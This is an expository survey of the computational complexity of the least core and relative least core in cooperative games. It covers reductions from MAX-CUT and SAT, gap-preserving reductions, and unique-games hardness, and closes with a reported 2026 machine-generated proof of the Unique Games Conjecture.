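Hatano and Yoshida (2017), in *Computing Least Cores of Supermodular Cooperative Games*, study graph games with nonnegative edge weights, where a coalition's profit is the total weight of the edges inside it. They prove that the least core value is minus half the weight of the minimum cut. The allocation and the pairing of S with N∖S are the same as before, but the sign is reversed. If every edge is worth 2 and each player receives their degree, each coalition S receives cut(S) more than it could earn alone. The coalition with the smallest cut is therefore the closest to leaving, and standard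 flow algorithms find it in polynomial time. In the five-cycle, the minimum cut has 2 edges and the least core value is −2, so every coalition would lose at least 2 by leaving.

Duality fills in the remaining case, where a coalition's cost is twice the number of edges that touch it.

| Each edge counts 2 when | As a cost | As a profit |
|---|---|---|
| both ends are in S | maximum cut: NP-hard | −minimum cut: polynomial time |
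| at least one end is in S | −minimum cut: polynomial time | maximum cut: NP-hard |

The easy cases belong to two larger easy classes, submodular costs and supermodular profits. For supermodular profits, Maggiorano and colleagues give a combinatorial algorithm that computes the least core value and reduces the number of oracle calls by a factor of n³ compared with earlier methods.

The value also becomes easy if a regulator charges a breakaway coalition for each of its members, as in the weak ε-core, instead of a flat amount. The constraints are then x(S) ≤ v(S) + ε|S|. With supermodular costs, the constraints for single players imply all the others, because a coalition never costs less than its members would cost separately. The smallest possible ε is therefore

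(v(N) − Σ v({i})) / n.

In Schulz and Uhan's game, a single player has zero cost, so ε is the average degree of the graph, which is 2 per member for the five-cycle. *Algorithmic Solutions for Maximizing Shareable Costs* (2023) notes this contrast between the two kinds of penalty.

The shortcut relies on supermodularity, so it does not contradict Deng and Papadimitriou's hardness result for the weak ε-core of graph games with both positive and negative edge weights.

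### A known allocation with an unknown value

Computing the degrees of a graph with a million edges takes a fraction of a second, and the proof shows that they are in the least core. But finding the least core value of the same game requires solving MAX-CUT. So a regulator could tell every firm what to pay under a least objectionable division without being able to work out the smallest penalty that would keep the firms together.

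This is less paradoxical if we write the least core value as a minimum of maxima:

least core value = min over x of max over S of (x(S) − v(S)).

The outer problem is to choose an allocation, and the inner problem is to find the coalition most dissatisfied with it. An allocation based on the vertex degrees solves the outer problem for every graph, leaving only the inner problem, which is an instance of MAX-CUT. Uhan therefore notes that the value may be hard to compute even when a least core allocation is known.

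The proof shows that the degree-based allocation is optimal without computing the optimum, because it compares the two bounds coalition by coalition. For each coalition S, any allocation must have a z of at least cut(S), and the degree-based allocation gives S a dissatisfaction of exactly cut(S). Taking the largest value over all S, both bounds equal the size of the maximum cut.

The reduction proves that the least core value is hard to compute, because an algorithm for the value would output the size of a maximum cut. The proof holds even though the degrees give a least core allocation, since they can be read directly from the MAX-CUT instance. But an algorithm that only had to find an allocation could return the degrees every time, which would provide no new information about the cuts. The reduction therefore gives no evidence that least core allocations are hard to find.

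Later papers sometimes blur this distinction. *A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games* (2025), for example, cites Schulz and Uhan for the claim that "computing the least-core" is strongly NP-hard in scheduling games with supermodular costs. Schulz and Uhan's strong NP-hardness theorem is about the least core value for supermodular costs in general. In their scheduling games, the Shapley value is a least core allocation, so such an allocation is easy to find.

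### Finding an allocation in other supermodular games

The degree allocation works because it gives every coalition S and its complement the same dissatisfaction, which is half of v(N) − v(S) − v(N∖S), the extra cost of keeping the two together. The same proof shows that in any cost game, an allocation with this property for every S is in the least core. If such an allocation exists, it is easy to find, because applying the condition to single players shows that each must pay the average of what it costs alone and what it adds by joining last.

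Many supermodular games have no such allocation. Uhan gives an example with four jobs that take 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours on two identical machines, where v(S) is the smallest possible sum of the completion times of the jobs in S. Two jobs can run at the same time, so a pair costs the sum of its lengths. All four jobs together cost 13, but the averages sum to 13.5. The Shapley value is not in the least core, because it gives some pair a dissatisfaction of 5/3, while the least core value is 3/2. Charging each job its own length plus 3/4 achieves 3/2. Every pair then pays 3/2 more than it would alone, and larger coalitions have a lower dissatisfaction.

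In that game, pairing a coalition with its complement still gives the right value, because the two pairs cost 10 separately and 13 together. Even this can fail. Schulz and Uhan list all the coalition costs of a supermodular game with five players, where v(N) = 22 and the least core value is 19/5. The best bound from any coalition and its complement is only 7/2. To prove 19/5, one has to combine four overlapping coalitions:

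- {1, 3, 4}, which costs 6 and which we use twice
- {1, 2, 5}, which costs 12
- {2, 3, 5}, which costs 10
- {2, 4, 5}, which costs 13

Adding up these constraints counts every player three times, so 3 × 22 ≤ 12 + 12 + 10 + 13 + 5z, and z is at least 19/5.

Schulz and Uhan use the same five-player game to rule out another approach, which is to look for a least core allocation among those under which no coalition pays less than it would cost alone. Simple formulas produce such allocations for any supermodular cost game. The degrees are an example, since a cut never has a negative size. In the five-player game, none of these allocations is in the least core, because the best of them leaves a dissatisfaction of 31/8, slightly more than 19/5.

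A proof that allocations are hard to find would need a family of games in which the answer to a hard problem can be read from the shares. Faigle, Kern and Paulusma found such a family among minimum-cost spanning tree games in 2000. They proved, by a reduction from minimum cover problems, that computing any allocation in the least core of these games is NP-hard in general. Their result does not settle the supermodular case, because spanning tree games always have a nonempty core and so cannot have supermodular costs, except in trivial cases. Uhan listed the complexity of finding a least core allocation for supermodular costs as an open problem in 2008, as did Schulz and Uhan in 2013.

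## From SAT to the relative least core value

When influencers earn 1 for every person they reach, the least core value of their game is the size of a maximum cut, but the relative least core value can be computed in polynomial time. With submodular profits, a group never earns more than the total its members could earn separately, so the coalition that loses the largest proportion of its profit is always a single player. This argument no longer holds if advertisers ignore campaigns below a threshold size, and Chen and colleagues prove by a reduction from SAT that the relative least core value is then NP-hard to compute.

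### Profit above a threshold

Let σ(S) be the expected number of people whom a coalition S reaches, and let η be a threshold. A coalition is successful if σ(S) ≥ η, in which case it earns σ(S); otherwise it earns nothing. The function σ is submodular, but the profit need not be. If two influencers each reach three people, with no overlap, and η = 6, the first to join adds nothing and the second adds 6.

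It is easy to decide whether the core of such a game is empty. If there is a veto player, someone without whom no coalition succeeds, then giving this player everything is a core allocation, because every coalition that earns anything contains them. If there is no veto player, then N∖{i} succeeds for every player i, so a core allocation can give i at most σ(N) − σ(N∖{i}), which is what i adds by joining last. By submodularity, these last contributions add up to at most σ(N), with equality only if each player adds the same amount to every coalition. Without a veto player, the core is therefore empty unless σ(S) is always the sum of what the members of S reach individually. An algorithm can check both conditions using the 2n + 1 values of σ for the grand coalition, each single player, and each coalition that leaves out one player.

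For the relative least core value r*, shares must be non-negative, and only successful coalitions impose a constraint, which is x(S) ≥ (1 − r)σ(S). r* is positive exactly when the core is empty.

### Testing an allocation by looking for dominating sets

A dominating set of a graph is a set of nodes such that every node outside it has a neighbour in it. Deciding whether a graph has one with at most k nodes is NP-complete. Chen and colleagues turn a graph on n nodes into a game by placing one influencer and one member of the public at each node. An influencer reaches the members of the public at its own node and at neighbouring nodes. The threshold is n, so the successful coalitions are exactly the dominating sets, and each earns n.

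Let x be the allocation that gives every player 1, and let r = 1 − (k + 1)/n. A dominating set S receives |S|, and its constraint requires at least (1 − r)n = k + 1. Therefore (x, r) is feasible exactly when every dominating set has more than k nodes. A polynomial-time algorithm for the separation problem would decide whether the graph has a dominating set of at most k nodes, so none exists unless P = NP.

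On a five-cycle, players 1 and 3 together reach everyone, but no single player does. For k = 1 we test r = 0.6, and the equal allocation passes. For k = 2 we test r = 0.4, and the equal allocation fails because players 1 and 3 receive 2 in total, but their constraint requires 3.

### Why the value could still be easy to compute

The ellipsoid method also reduces separation to optimisation, so an algorithm that could optimise every linear objective over a feasible region could also solve the region's separation problem. So if separation is hard, some linear objective is hard to optimise, but that objective need not be the least core program's, which is to minimise r.

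A star shows how much the two problems can differ. In a star with three leaves, the centre alone is a dominating set, so the equal allocation gives a successful coalition only 1 of the 4 it could earn. But the relative least core value depends on the best allocation. The centre and the set of all three leaves are disjoint, and each could earn 4, so one of them must receive at most 2. Giving the centre 2 and each leaf 2/3 achieves r* = 1/2. The same argument gives r* = 1/2 for a star with any number of leaves.

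By linear programming duality, r* in these games can be found from a packing of dominating sets. Each dominating set gets a non-negative weight, and the sets containing any one node can have a total weight of at most 1. If p is the largest possible total weight of all the sets, then r* = 1 − 1/p. The star has p = 2, so r* = 1/2. The five-cycle has p = 5/2, because each of its five pairs of non-neighbours can have weight 1/2, so r* = 3/5. Chen and colleagues describe the same problem as an adversarial form of set cover, in which an adversary distributes a fixed total weight to make the lightest cover as heavy as possible.

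Faigle, Kern and colleagues (1997) studied the problem of testing core membership in *On the Complexity of Testing Membership in the Core*. The problem is NP-hard for minimum-cost spanning tree games, but finding a core allocation in these games is easy: each player pays for the first link on its path to the supplier in the cheapest network. Because testing can be hard even when finding is easy, the hardness of finding least core allocations needed a separate proof, which Faigle, Kern and Paulusma gave in *Note on the Computational Complexity of Least Core Concepts*.

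### A separation result for hypergraph games

*Cooperative Games with Bounded Dependency Degree* proves a similar separation result for the ordinary least core. It uses hypergraph games, which generalise graph games by allowing weights on sets of any number of players. The reduction starts from the hard problem of finding a large independent set (a set of nodes with no edges between them) in a graph G with q nodes, each with three neighbours.

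- Each node of G becomes a pair of players who earn 3 together.
- Each edge of G subtracts 1 from any coalition that contains all four players at its two ends.
- Two extra players earn q/2 together.

The grand coalition earns 3q − 3q/2 + q/2 = 2q. The test allocation gives 1 to each player who comes from a node and nothing to the two extra players. Consider a coalition made up of the extra players and the pairs for some set I of nodes. Its dissatisfaction is

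|I| − (number of edges inside I) + q/2.

Removing one end of each edge inside I leaves an independent set with at least |I| minus the number of those edges nodes. The largest dissatisfaction is therefore the size of the largest independent set plus q/2, so finding the most dissatisfied coalition is NP-hard, even when each player's contribution depends on at most seven others. When it depends on at most two others, the separation problem can be solved in polynomial time.

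The test allocation is far from the least core, because it gives nothing to two players who could earn q/2. If we give them q/2 and split the rest equally, each pair gets 3/2. The dissatisfaction of a coalition of complete pairs, with or without the extra players, is then half the size of the cut around its nodes. Adding the constraints for a coalition and its complement, as in the MAX-CUT proof, shows that no allocation does better. The least core value of this game is therefore half the size of a maximum cut of G.

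For example, if G has four nodes, all joined to one another, the largest dissatisfaction under the test allocation is 1 + 2 = 3, while the least core value is 4/2 = 2. Computing the least core value is NP-hard in this family because MAX-CUT is NP-hard even when every node has three neighbours. The reduction from independent sets does not prove this hardness result.

### Building a game from a formula

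To prove that r* itself is hard to compute, Chen and colleagues had to control the best allocation, not just a chosen one. They start from a formula F with variables z₁, …, zₙ and m clauses, and assume m > 4n, which loses no generality because they can repeat clauses.

The public consists of two people for each variable, one person for each clause, and one further person, w. Write M = 2n + m for the number of people other than w. There are 4n + 2 players:

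| Players | Number | People each one certainly reaches | Chance of reaching w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sᵢ | n | both people for zᵢ, and every clause containing zᵢ | 0 |
| Tᵢ | n | both people for zᵢ, and every clause containing not zᵢ | 0 |
| uᵢ | n + 1 | clause i if i ≤ n; uₙ₊₁ reaches all the remaining clauses | 1 − (1/2)^(1/(n+1)) |
| vᵢ | n | nobody | 1 − (1/2)^(1/n) |
| Q | 1 | everyone except w | 1/2 |

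The threshold is η = M + 1/2, so to succeed a coalition must reach all M people other than w, and reach w with probability at least 1/2. It cannot make up for missing one of the M people, because w adds less than 1.

The players reach w independently. A coalition with a of the u players, b of the v players and no Q misses w with probability

(1/2)^(a/(n+1) + b/n).

It therefore reaches w with probability at least 1/2 exactly when a/(n + 1) + b/n ≥ 1. All n of the v players are enough, and so are all n + 1 of the u players. Any mixture needs at least n + 1 players, because a u player adds less to the sum than a v player. So the v players are the only set of n players that meets this requirement.

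These probabilities are irrational, but we can safely round them up after a number of digits proportional to log n. If a coalition falls short of the requirement, a/(n + 1) + b/n is at most 1 − 1/(n(n + 1)), which leaves room for small rounding errors. Computing a coalition's expected reach takes only a count and one product, so the hardness does not come from evaluating the profit function.

The grand coalition reaches the M people for certain and misses w with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. The players therefore have P = M + 7/8 to divide. The theorem is that

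r* ≥ 1 − P/(3η) if F is satisfiable, and r* < 1 − P/(3η) if it is not.

### When the formula is satisfiable

Given a satisfying assignment, the first coalition consists of Sᵢ for each true variable, Tᵢ for each false variable, and all the v players. Its members reach every clause because the assignment satisfies F. They also reach both people for every variable, because the coalition contains either Sᵢ or Tᵢ for each i. The v players reach w with probability 1/2.

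The second coalition consists of the remaining S and T players and all the u players. It again has one of Sᵢ and Tᵢ for each i, so it reaches both people for every variable. Its S and T players may miss some clauses, but the u players reach them all. The third coalition is Q alone.

All three coalitions have an expected reach of exactly η, and each player belongs to exactly one of them. Their shares add up to P, so one of them gets at most P/3, although it could earn η. Therefore r* ≥ 1 − P/(3η).

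### When it is not

A successful coalition without Q needs at least one of Sᵢ and Tᵢ for each i, because otherwise it would miss the people for that variable. It also needs at least n of the u and v players to reach w with sufficient probability, so it has at least 2n members.

A successful coalition without Q that has exactly 2n members must contain all the v players, no u players, and exactly one of Sᵢ and Tᵢ for each i. Only its S and T players can reach the clauses, so they define a satisfying assignment. So if F is unsatisfiable, every successful coalition without Q has at least 2n + 1 members. The published proof gives this bound for every successful coalition, which is incorrect because Q succeeds alone, but the rest of the proof uses the bound only for coalitions without Q.

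There are 4n + 1 players other than Q, so any coalition of 2n + 1 of them is a majority. Two successful coalitions without Q must therefore overlap, and there can no longer be three disjoint successful coalitions. An equal split takes advantage of this. Give Q a share of P/3 and divide the remaining 2P/3 equally. A successful coalition without Q then gets at least

(2n + 1)/(4n + 1) × 2P/3 = P/3 × (1 + 1/(4n + 1)).

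Without Q, a coalition can reach w with probability at most 3/4, so it earns at most M + 3/4. This bound is 1 + 1/(4M + 2) times η, and that factor is smaller than 1 + 1/(4n + 1) because M > n. Every successful coalition without Q therefore gets more than a fraction P/(3η) of its profit.

A coalition of Q and at least one other player also gets more than this fraction, because the additional players raise the coalition's profit by at most 3/8, and even one additional player's share is more than P/(3η) times that increase. Only Q by itself gets exactly P/(3η). We can therefore move a small amount from the other players to Q so that every successful coalition gets more than P/(3η), which proves r* < 1 − P/(3η).

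If we had an algorithm that computed r*, we could decide SAT by comparing r* with this number. Computing the relative least core value is therefore NP-hard, even when every coalition's profit is quick to calculate.

### One variable and five clauses

Let n = 1 and m = 5. Then M = 7, η = 7.5 and P = 7.875, and the number that separates the two cases is

1 − 7.875/22.5 = 0.65.

The six players are S₁, T₁, u₁, u₂, v₁ and Q. Each u player reaches w with probability 1 − 1/√2 (about 0.293), and v₁ and Q each reach w with probability 1/2.

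Suppose first that the formula consists of five copies of the clause z. Setting z true satisfies it, and the three disjoint coalitions are {S₁, v₁}, {T₁, u₁, u₂} and {Q}. Each could earn 7.5, but at least one of them gets at most 2.625, or 35 per cent of that. If each coalition gets 2.625, split equally among its members, then every other successful coalition also gets at least 35 per cent of what it could earn. So r* is exactly 0.65.

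If we change the fifth clause to not z, the coalition {S₁, v₁} misses that clause and earns nothing. Without Q, the smallest successful coalitions now have three members. Suppose Q gets 2.9 and the other five players get 0.995 each, which again adds up to 7.875.

| Successful coalition | Could earn | Gets | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 7.5 | 2.9 | 38.7% |
| S₁, T₁, v₁ | 7.5 | 2.985 | 39.8% |
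| S₁, v₁, u₂ | 7.646 | 2.985 | 39.0% |
| S₁, u₁, u₂ | 7.5 | 2.985 | 39.8% |
| T₁, u₁, u₂ | 7.5 | 2.985 | 39.8% |

Larger coalitions get a higher fraction. This allocation achieves r of about 0.613, so r* is below 0.65, as the theorem requires.

Unequal shares do better still. About 3.13 for Q, 1.56 for u₂, 1.52 for S₁, 1.50 for T₁, 0.10 for v₁ and 0.06 for u₁ reduce r to about 0.583. No allocation can improve on this. Each player other than Q belongs to exactly two of the coalitions {S₁, T₁, v₁, u₁}, {S₁, v₁, u₂} and {T₁, u₁, u₂}, which could earn about 7.646, 7.646 and 7.5. Adding half of each of their constraints to the constraint for Q gives

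7.875 ≥ (1 − r)(11.396 + 7.5),

so r is at least 0.583.

### A gap that shrinks

A reduction can rule out approximation within some constant factor only if the values for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas differ by at least that factor, however large the formula. The equal split in this proof does not guarantee such a gap.

Let f be the smallest fraction of its profit that any successful coalition gets, so that r = 1 − f. Q must get at least fη. So must the coalition formed by all the u players and one of Sᵢ and Tᵢ for each i, which always succeeds and has 2n + 1 members. If all players other than Q get equal shares, these two requirements give

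P ≥ fη + fη(4n + 1)/(2n + 1), and so f ≤ (P/η) × (2n + 1)/(6n + 2).

This upper limit exceeds P/(3η) by (P/η)/(18n + 6). The difference is about 0.044 for n = 1. For n = 100 and m = 401, it is less than 0.0006, while the threshold between the two cases is about 0.666. An algorithm with an error of 1 per cent could therefore give the same answer for a satisfiable and an unsatisfiable formula of this size without contradicting the proof.

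Better allocations cannot restore the gap, because for some unsatisfiable formulas r* itself is close to 1 − P/(3η). For example, let n = 2ᵏ with k ≥ 1, and let the first n clauses be all the clauses that contain each of the first k variables once, plain or negated. Every assignment violates exactly one of them. The remaining clauses are all copies of zₙ, and we consider only assignments in which zₙ is true.

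For each such assignment, form the same three coalitions as in the satisfiable case. The first one misses a single clause, say clause j, so add uⱼ to it. All three are now successful, and they overlap only in uⱼ. As we run through the n settings of the first k variables, keeping the other variables fixed, each of u₁, …, uₙ is the overlapping player once. On average, the shares of the three coalitions therefore add up to at most (1 + 1/n)P. For at least one setting, some coalition gets at most a third of that, so

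r* ≥ 1 − (1 + 1/n)P/(3η).

This is only about 1/(3n) below the number that separates the two cases. For satisfiable formulas, r* can't be much above that number, because 2P/3 can be split equally among the players other than Q, and every successful coalition without Q has at least 2n of those 4n + 1 players. Both kinds of formula can therefore give values that approach 2/3 as n grows, so even a closer analysis of this construction could not prove that r* is hard to approximate within a constant factor. Chen and colleagues leave designing an approximation algorithm to future work.

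The reduction rules out a fully polynomial approximation scheme, which gets within a factor of 1 + ε of the optimum in time polynomial in both the input size and 1/ε. The difference between the optimal values for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, so running the scheme with an ε of that order would distinguish the two cases and decide SAT in polynomial time.

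A reduction with the same structure gives a much smaller gap for weighted voting games. In *Bounds on the Cost of Stabilizing a Cooperative Game*, Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2018) study the smallest factor by which an outsider must increase the total payment to make a stable division possible. This factor equals 1/(1 − r*), because dividing every share by 1 − r* gives each coalition at least what it could earn. For the three hospitals, where r* = 1/5, the factor is 1.25.

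The reduction starts from PARTITION, the problem of dividing a list of whole numbers with sum 2K into two parts with equal sums. The numbers become the players' weights, and the quota is K. If an equal division exists, the two parts are disjoint winning coalitions, so one of them gets at most half of the total payment of 1, and r* is at least 1/2. If no equal division exists, every winning coalition weighs at least K + 1. Paying players in proportion to their weights then gives each winning coalition at least (K + 1)/(2K), so r* is at most 1/2 − 1/(2K).

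K can be exponentially large in the input length, so this gap can be exponentially small. A gap this small does not rule out a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, and Bachrach and colleagues give one for the subsidy in weighted voting games.

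## How far the least core value resists approximation

The reduction from SAT to the relative least core value has a gap that shrinks as the formulas grow, so it rules out only very accurate algorithms. The reduction from MAX-CUT to the least core value gives a much stronger limit, a factor of about 1.138, because the two optima are equal. For nearly twenty years theorists could prove this limit only by assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, but since 2026 they have needed to assume only that P differs from NP.

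### Why ratios survive the reduction

Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm approximates the least core value z* within a factor β, so its output z satisfies z* ≤ z ≤ βz*. Given a graph whose maximum cut has c* edges, we build Schulz and Uhan's game and run the algorithm on it. In this game z* = c*, so z lies between c* and βc*. Chen and colleagues give this step explicitly for their influencers, then divide z by β to get a number between c*/β and c*.

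The hardness theorems for MAX-CUT give two fractions a > b for which it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs where some cut contains at least a fraction a of the edges from graphs where every cut contains at most a fraction b. This is stronger than saying that large cuts are hard to find, and the stronger form is needed because the approximation algorithm outputs a number, not a cut. An algorithm with a factor β < a/b would distinguish the two kinds of graph, because on a graph with m edges it outputs at least am in the first case and at most βbm < am in the second. A reduction that carries such a gap from one problem to another is called gap-preserving.

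A reduction that multiplied every optimum by the same constant would also preserve the gap, but one that added a large constant would not. If the least core value were the maximum cut plus 10m, optima of 0.845m and 0.742m would become 10.845m and 10.742m, and their ratio would fall from 1.138 to less than 1.01. The reduction from independent sets to hypergraph games adds such a term, q/2. Deng and Papadimitriou's reduction to core emptiness preserves no ratio, because it depends only on whether K − c is negative.

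### A check of three bits

The first strong bound for MAX-CUT comes from the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem. By this theorem, every "yes" answer to an NP problem has a certificate that a verifier can check by reading a constant number of randomly chosen bits. The verifier always accepts a correct certificate. If the answer is "no", it rejects any certificate with at least some fixed probability. We can treat each bit of the certificate as an unknown and each check as a constraint. Then either some assignment satisfies all the constraints, or every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of them, so there is already a gap between the two cases.

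Håstad (2001) found a verifier that reads only three bits and checks whether their sum is odd or even. So for any ε > 0, it is NP-hard to tell a system of three-bit parity equations in which some assignment satisfies a fraction 1 − ε of the equations from one in which no assignment satisfies more than ½ + ε. The first fraction cannot be 1, because Gaussian elimination quickly solves any fully satisfiable system, and the second cannot be below ½, because a random assignment satisfies half of the equations on average.

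The reduction from equations to cuts replaces each equation with a small graph called a gadget. All the gadgets share a reference node r, whose side of the cut stands for 0. For the equation "x + y + z is odd", we can join each pair of the nodes r, x, y and z by an edge of weight 1, and join each of the four to a new node h by an edge of weight 2.

- If the sum is odd, one of the four nodes is alone on its side. The edges among the four contribute 3 to the cut. Placing h with the lone node adds 6, for a total of 9.
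- If the sum is even, the four nodes split 4–0 or 2–2. The best position for h then gives 0 + 8 or 4 + 4, so the total is 8 in both cases.

Violating the equation therefore lowers the total by exactly 1. For even equations, Trevisan, Sorkin, Sudan and Williamson found a gadget with a total of 8 when the equation holds and 7 when it is violated. Replacing every variable by its opposite turns odd equations into even ones and vice versa, so we can assume that at least half of the equations are even. If exactly half are, the maximum cut averages about 8.5 per equation when nearly all the equations can hold, and about 8 when only half can. The ratio is 8.5/8 = 17/16, and it is larger if more of the equations are even.

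Approximating either MAX-CUT or the least core value within any factor below 17/16 is therefore NP-hard. The reduction allows edge weights, because an edge of weight w can cost 2w in Schulz and Uhan's game and the proof that the two optima are equal still works. In August 2026, *Max-Cut without the Unique Games crutch*, an entry in an online list of open problems, still listed 17/16 as the best NP-hardness bound. The best algorithm had a factor of about 1.138, so the hardness of factors between these two was open.

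### Unique games

In a unique game, we are given a graph and k labels, and have to choose a label for each node. Each edge has a constraint that pairs off the labels at one end with the labels at the other, so the label at either end determines the only acceptable label at the other.

For example, let the labels be 0, 1 and 2, and let three nodes have the constraints

B = A + 1, C = B + 1 and A = C + 2 (modulo 3).

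Going once around the triangle adds 4, which is not a multiple of 3, so no labelling satisfies all three constraints. The labels A = 0, B = 1 and C = 2 satisfy the first two, so the best possible fraction is 2/3. MAX-CUT is a unique game with two labels, in which the ends of every edge must have different labels.

Deciding whether all the constraints of a unique game can hold is easy. We try each of the k labels at one node, and the constraints then determine the labels of every node connected to it. This method fails if even 1 per cent of the constraints must be violated, because we do not know which edges to rely on. Khot conjectured in 2002 that for every ε > 0 there is a number of labels k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish unique games where some labelling satisfies at least 1 − ε of the constraints from those where no labelling satisfies more than ε. The number of labels has to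 grow as ε shrinks, because a random labelling satisfies 1/k of the constraints on average.

Khot, Kindler, Mossel and O'Donnell (2007) used this conjecture to prove that no polynomial-time algorithm for MAX-CUT has an approximation factor below 1.138 unless P = NP. Their reduction replaces each node of a unique game with a cloud of graph nodes, built so that a large enough cut through the cloud reveals a label.

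### Dictators and majorities

A cloud has one node for each of the 2ᵏ strings of k bits. A cut assigns each string to one of two sides, so it is a function f from strings to {0, 1}. To encode label i, we put the strings whose ith bit is 1 on one side and the rest on the other. Theorists call this function a dictator, because it depends on a single bit, and they call the list of its 2ᵏ values the long code of i. With k = 3, label 2 puts 010, 011, 110 and 111 on one side and the other four strings on the other.

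The edges come from a randomised test that reads f at two places. The test has a parameter ρ between −1 and 0.

1. Choose a string x at random.
2. Form a string y by flipping each bit of x independently with probability (1 − ρ)/2.
3. Accept if f(x) and f(y) are different.

The weight of the edge between two strings is the probability that the test chooses them, so the weight of a cut is the probability that f passes the test. The parameter ρ is the correlation between corresponding bits of x and y. At ρ = −1, y is x with every bit flipped, and at ρ = 0 the two strings are independent.

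A dictator passes exactly when its own bit flips, which happens with probability (1 − ρ)/2, and no function has a higher probability of passing. The most dissatisfied coalitions in the cost game on this graph are therefore the sets of strings that agree in one particular bit.

We can also think of f as a voting rule. The string x records how k voters choose between two candidates, and each voter then changes sides with probability (1 − ρ)/2. The rule passes if the winner changes. At ρ ≈ −0.689, each voter changes sides with probability 84.5 per cent, so the winner under a dictatorship changes with the same probability. Under majority rule with three voters, the winner changes with probability (1 − ¾ρ − ¼ρ³)/2, or 79.9 per cent. The probability is 77.9 per cent with five voters and approaches 74.2 per cent as the number of voters grows.

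This limit has a geometric explanation. With many voters, one candidate's leads before and after the changes behave like two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ. We can generate such a pair by drawing two unit vectors in the plane at an angle of arccos(ρ) and taking their inner products with one random Gaussian vector. The winner changes when the two products have opposite signs, which happens when the line perpendicular to the random vector runs between the two unit vectors. The probability of this is arccos(ρ)/π. At ρ ≈ −0.689, the angle is about 134 degrees, so the probability is about 134/180.

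The influence of a bit is the probability that flipping it alone changes f. The "majority is stablest" theorem of Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz shows that a function in which every bit has small influence passes with probability at most arccos(ρ)/π, plus an error that goes to zero as the influences do. The name comes from the case of positive correlation, where large majorities are the low-influence rules whose winner is least likely to change. When the correlation is negative, most voters change sides, and large majorities become the low-influence rules most likely to change winner. Three-voter majority exceeds the bound, but the theorem doesn't cover it because each voter has an influence of ½.

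Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs*, describe this contrast between structured and random-looking cuts as the core of the reduction. Its strength depends on ρ:

| Correlation ρ | Dictator passes | Large majority passes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 1.125 |
| −0.689 | 0.845 | 0.742 | 1.138 |
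| −0.9 | 0.950 | 0.856 | 1.109 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ratio is largest at ρ ≈ −0.689, where it is the inverse of the Goemans–Williamson constant.

### From the test to MAX-CUT

Every label gives a single cloud an equally good cut, so one cloud alone does not encode a problem. The reduction has to join the clouds so that good cuts in different clouds correspond to labels that satisfy the constraints.

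The reduction starts from a unique game whose nodes form a left and a right side, with constraints only between the sides, and gives each right-hand node a cloud. To choose an edge of the new graph, it picks a random left-hand node u, two random neighbours w and w′ of u, and strings x and y as in the test. It rearranges the bits of x according to the constraint between u and w, and the bits of y according to the constraint between u and w′. The edge joins the rearranged x in w's cloud to the rearranged y in the cloud of w′. Because each constraint is a one-to-one pairing, the rearrangement only renames the bits, and a single bit of x still corresponds to a single bit in each cloud.

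Suppose some labelling satisfies a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints, and let the cut on each cloud be the dictator for its node's label. If the constraints from u to w and w′ both hold, both dictators read the bit for u's label, one in x and the other in y, so the edge crosses the cut with probability 0.845. The probability that at least one of the two constraints fails is at most 2ε, so the cut contains at least (1 − 2ε) × 0.845 of the total weight.

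For the other direction, suppose some cut contains more than 0.742 of the weight by a fixed margin. Then, for a noticeable share of the left-hand nodes u, the average of the neighbours' functions, with bits named after u's labels, must pass the test more often than a function without influential bits can. So the average has an influential bit, and many of the neighbours' functions have one in the matching position. Each function has only a short list of such bits if we measure influence in a way that discounts the part of the function that depends on many bits at once. If we choose each right-hand node's label at random from its list, and treat the left-hand nodes similarly, we satisfy a fixed fraction of the constraints on average. This fraction depends on the margin but not on k. If we start from unique games in which no labelling satisfies that many constraints, no such cut can exist.

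Under the conjecture, it is therefore NP-hard to distinguish a graph with a cut of nearly 0.845 of the total weight from one where no cut contains much more than 0.742. A better analysis cannot lower the second figure, because every graph built this way has a cut of about 0.742 when k is large. We get this cut by cutting each cloud by majority, since renaming the voters does not change who wins.

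### The gap in the least core

In Schulz and Uhan's game on a graph with m edges, the grand coalition costs 2m. It is NP-hard to tell games whose least core value is about 0.845m from games where it is about 0.742m, for any small error in these values. For example, if a million pairs of firms interfere with each other, no polynomial-time algorithm can always tell whether a regulator needs a penalty of about 845,000 (42 per cent of the total cost) or only about 742,000 (37 per cent) to keep the firms together, unless P = NP.

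This uncertainty is much smaller than that of the crudest estimate, which is to answer m for every graph with m edges. Every such graph has a cut with at least m/2 edges, so the least core value is between m/2 and m, and the estimate is within a factor of 2.

Chen and colleagues state their bound for influencers as 1.139, which they get by rounding the Goemans–Williamson constant to 0.878 and taking the inverse. The more precise value 0.87856 gives 1.1382. Their stated bound is slightly too strong, because a semidefinite program approximates the least core value of the games in their proof within a factor of 1.1383.

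### The conjecture becomes a theorem

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased internal model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. According to the catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the proof gives a deterministic polynomial-time reduction from 3SAT to unique games with a fixed set of labels. For any fixed ε and δ between 0 and ½, the reduction maps satisfiable formulas to games in which some labelling satisfies at least 1 − ε of the constraints, and unsatisfiable formulas to games in which no labelling satisfies more than δ of them.

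The proof has a formal version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, counts 475 files in this version, which covers the full statement and also proves the PCP theorem and Håstad's theorem on equations from scratch.

The best earlier evidence for the conjecture was a theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish unique games in which only half of the constraints can hold from those in which almost none can. This is not enough for MAX-CUT. If the best labelling satisfies half of the constraints, the dictators in neighbouring clouds read the same bit at most half of the time, and otherwise disagree with probability ½. Their cut then contains at most ½ × 0.845 + ½ × 0.5, or about 0.67, of the weight, which is less than the majority cut always contains.

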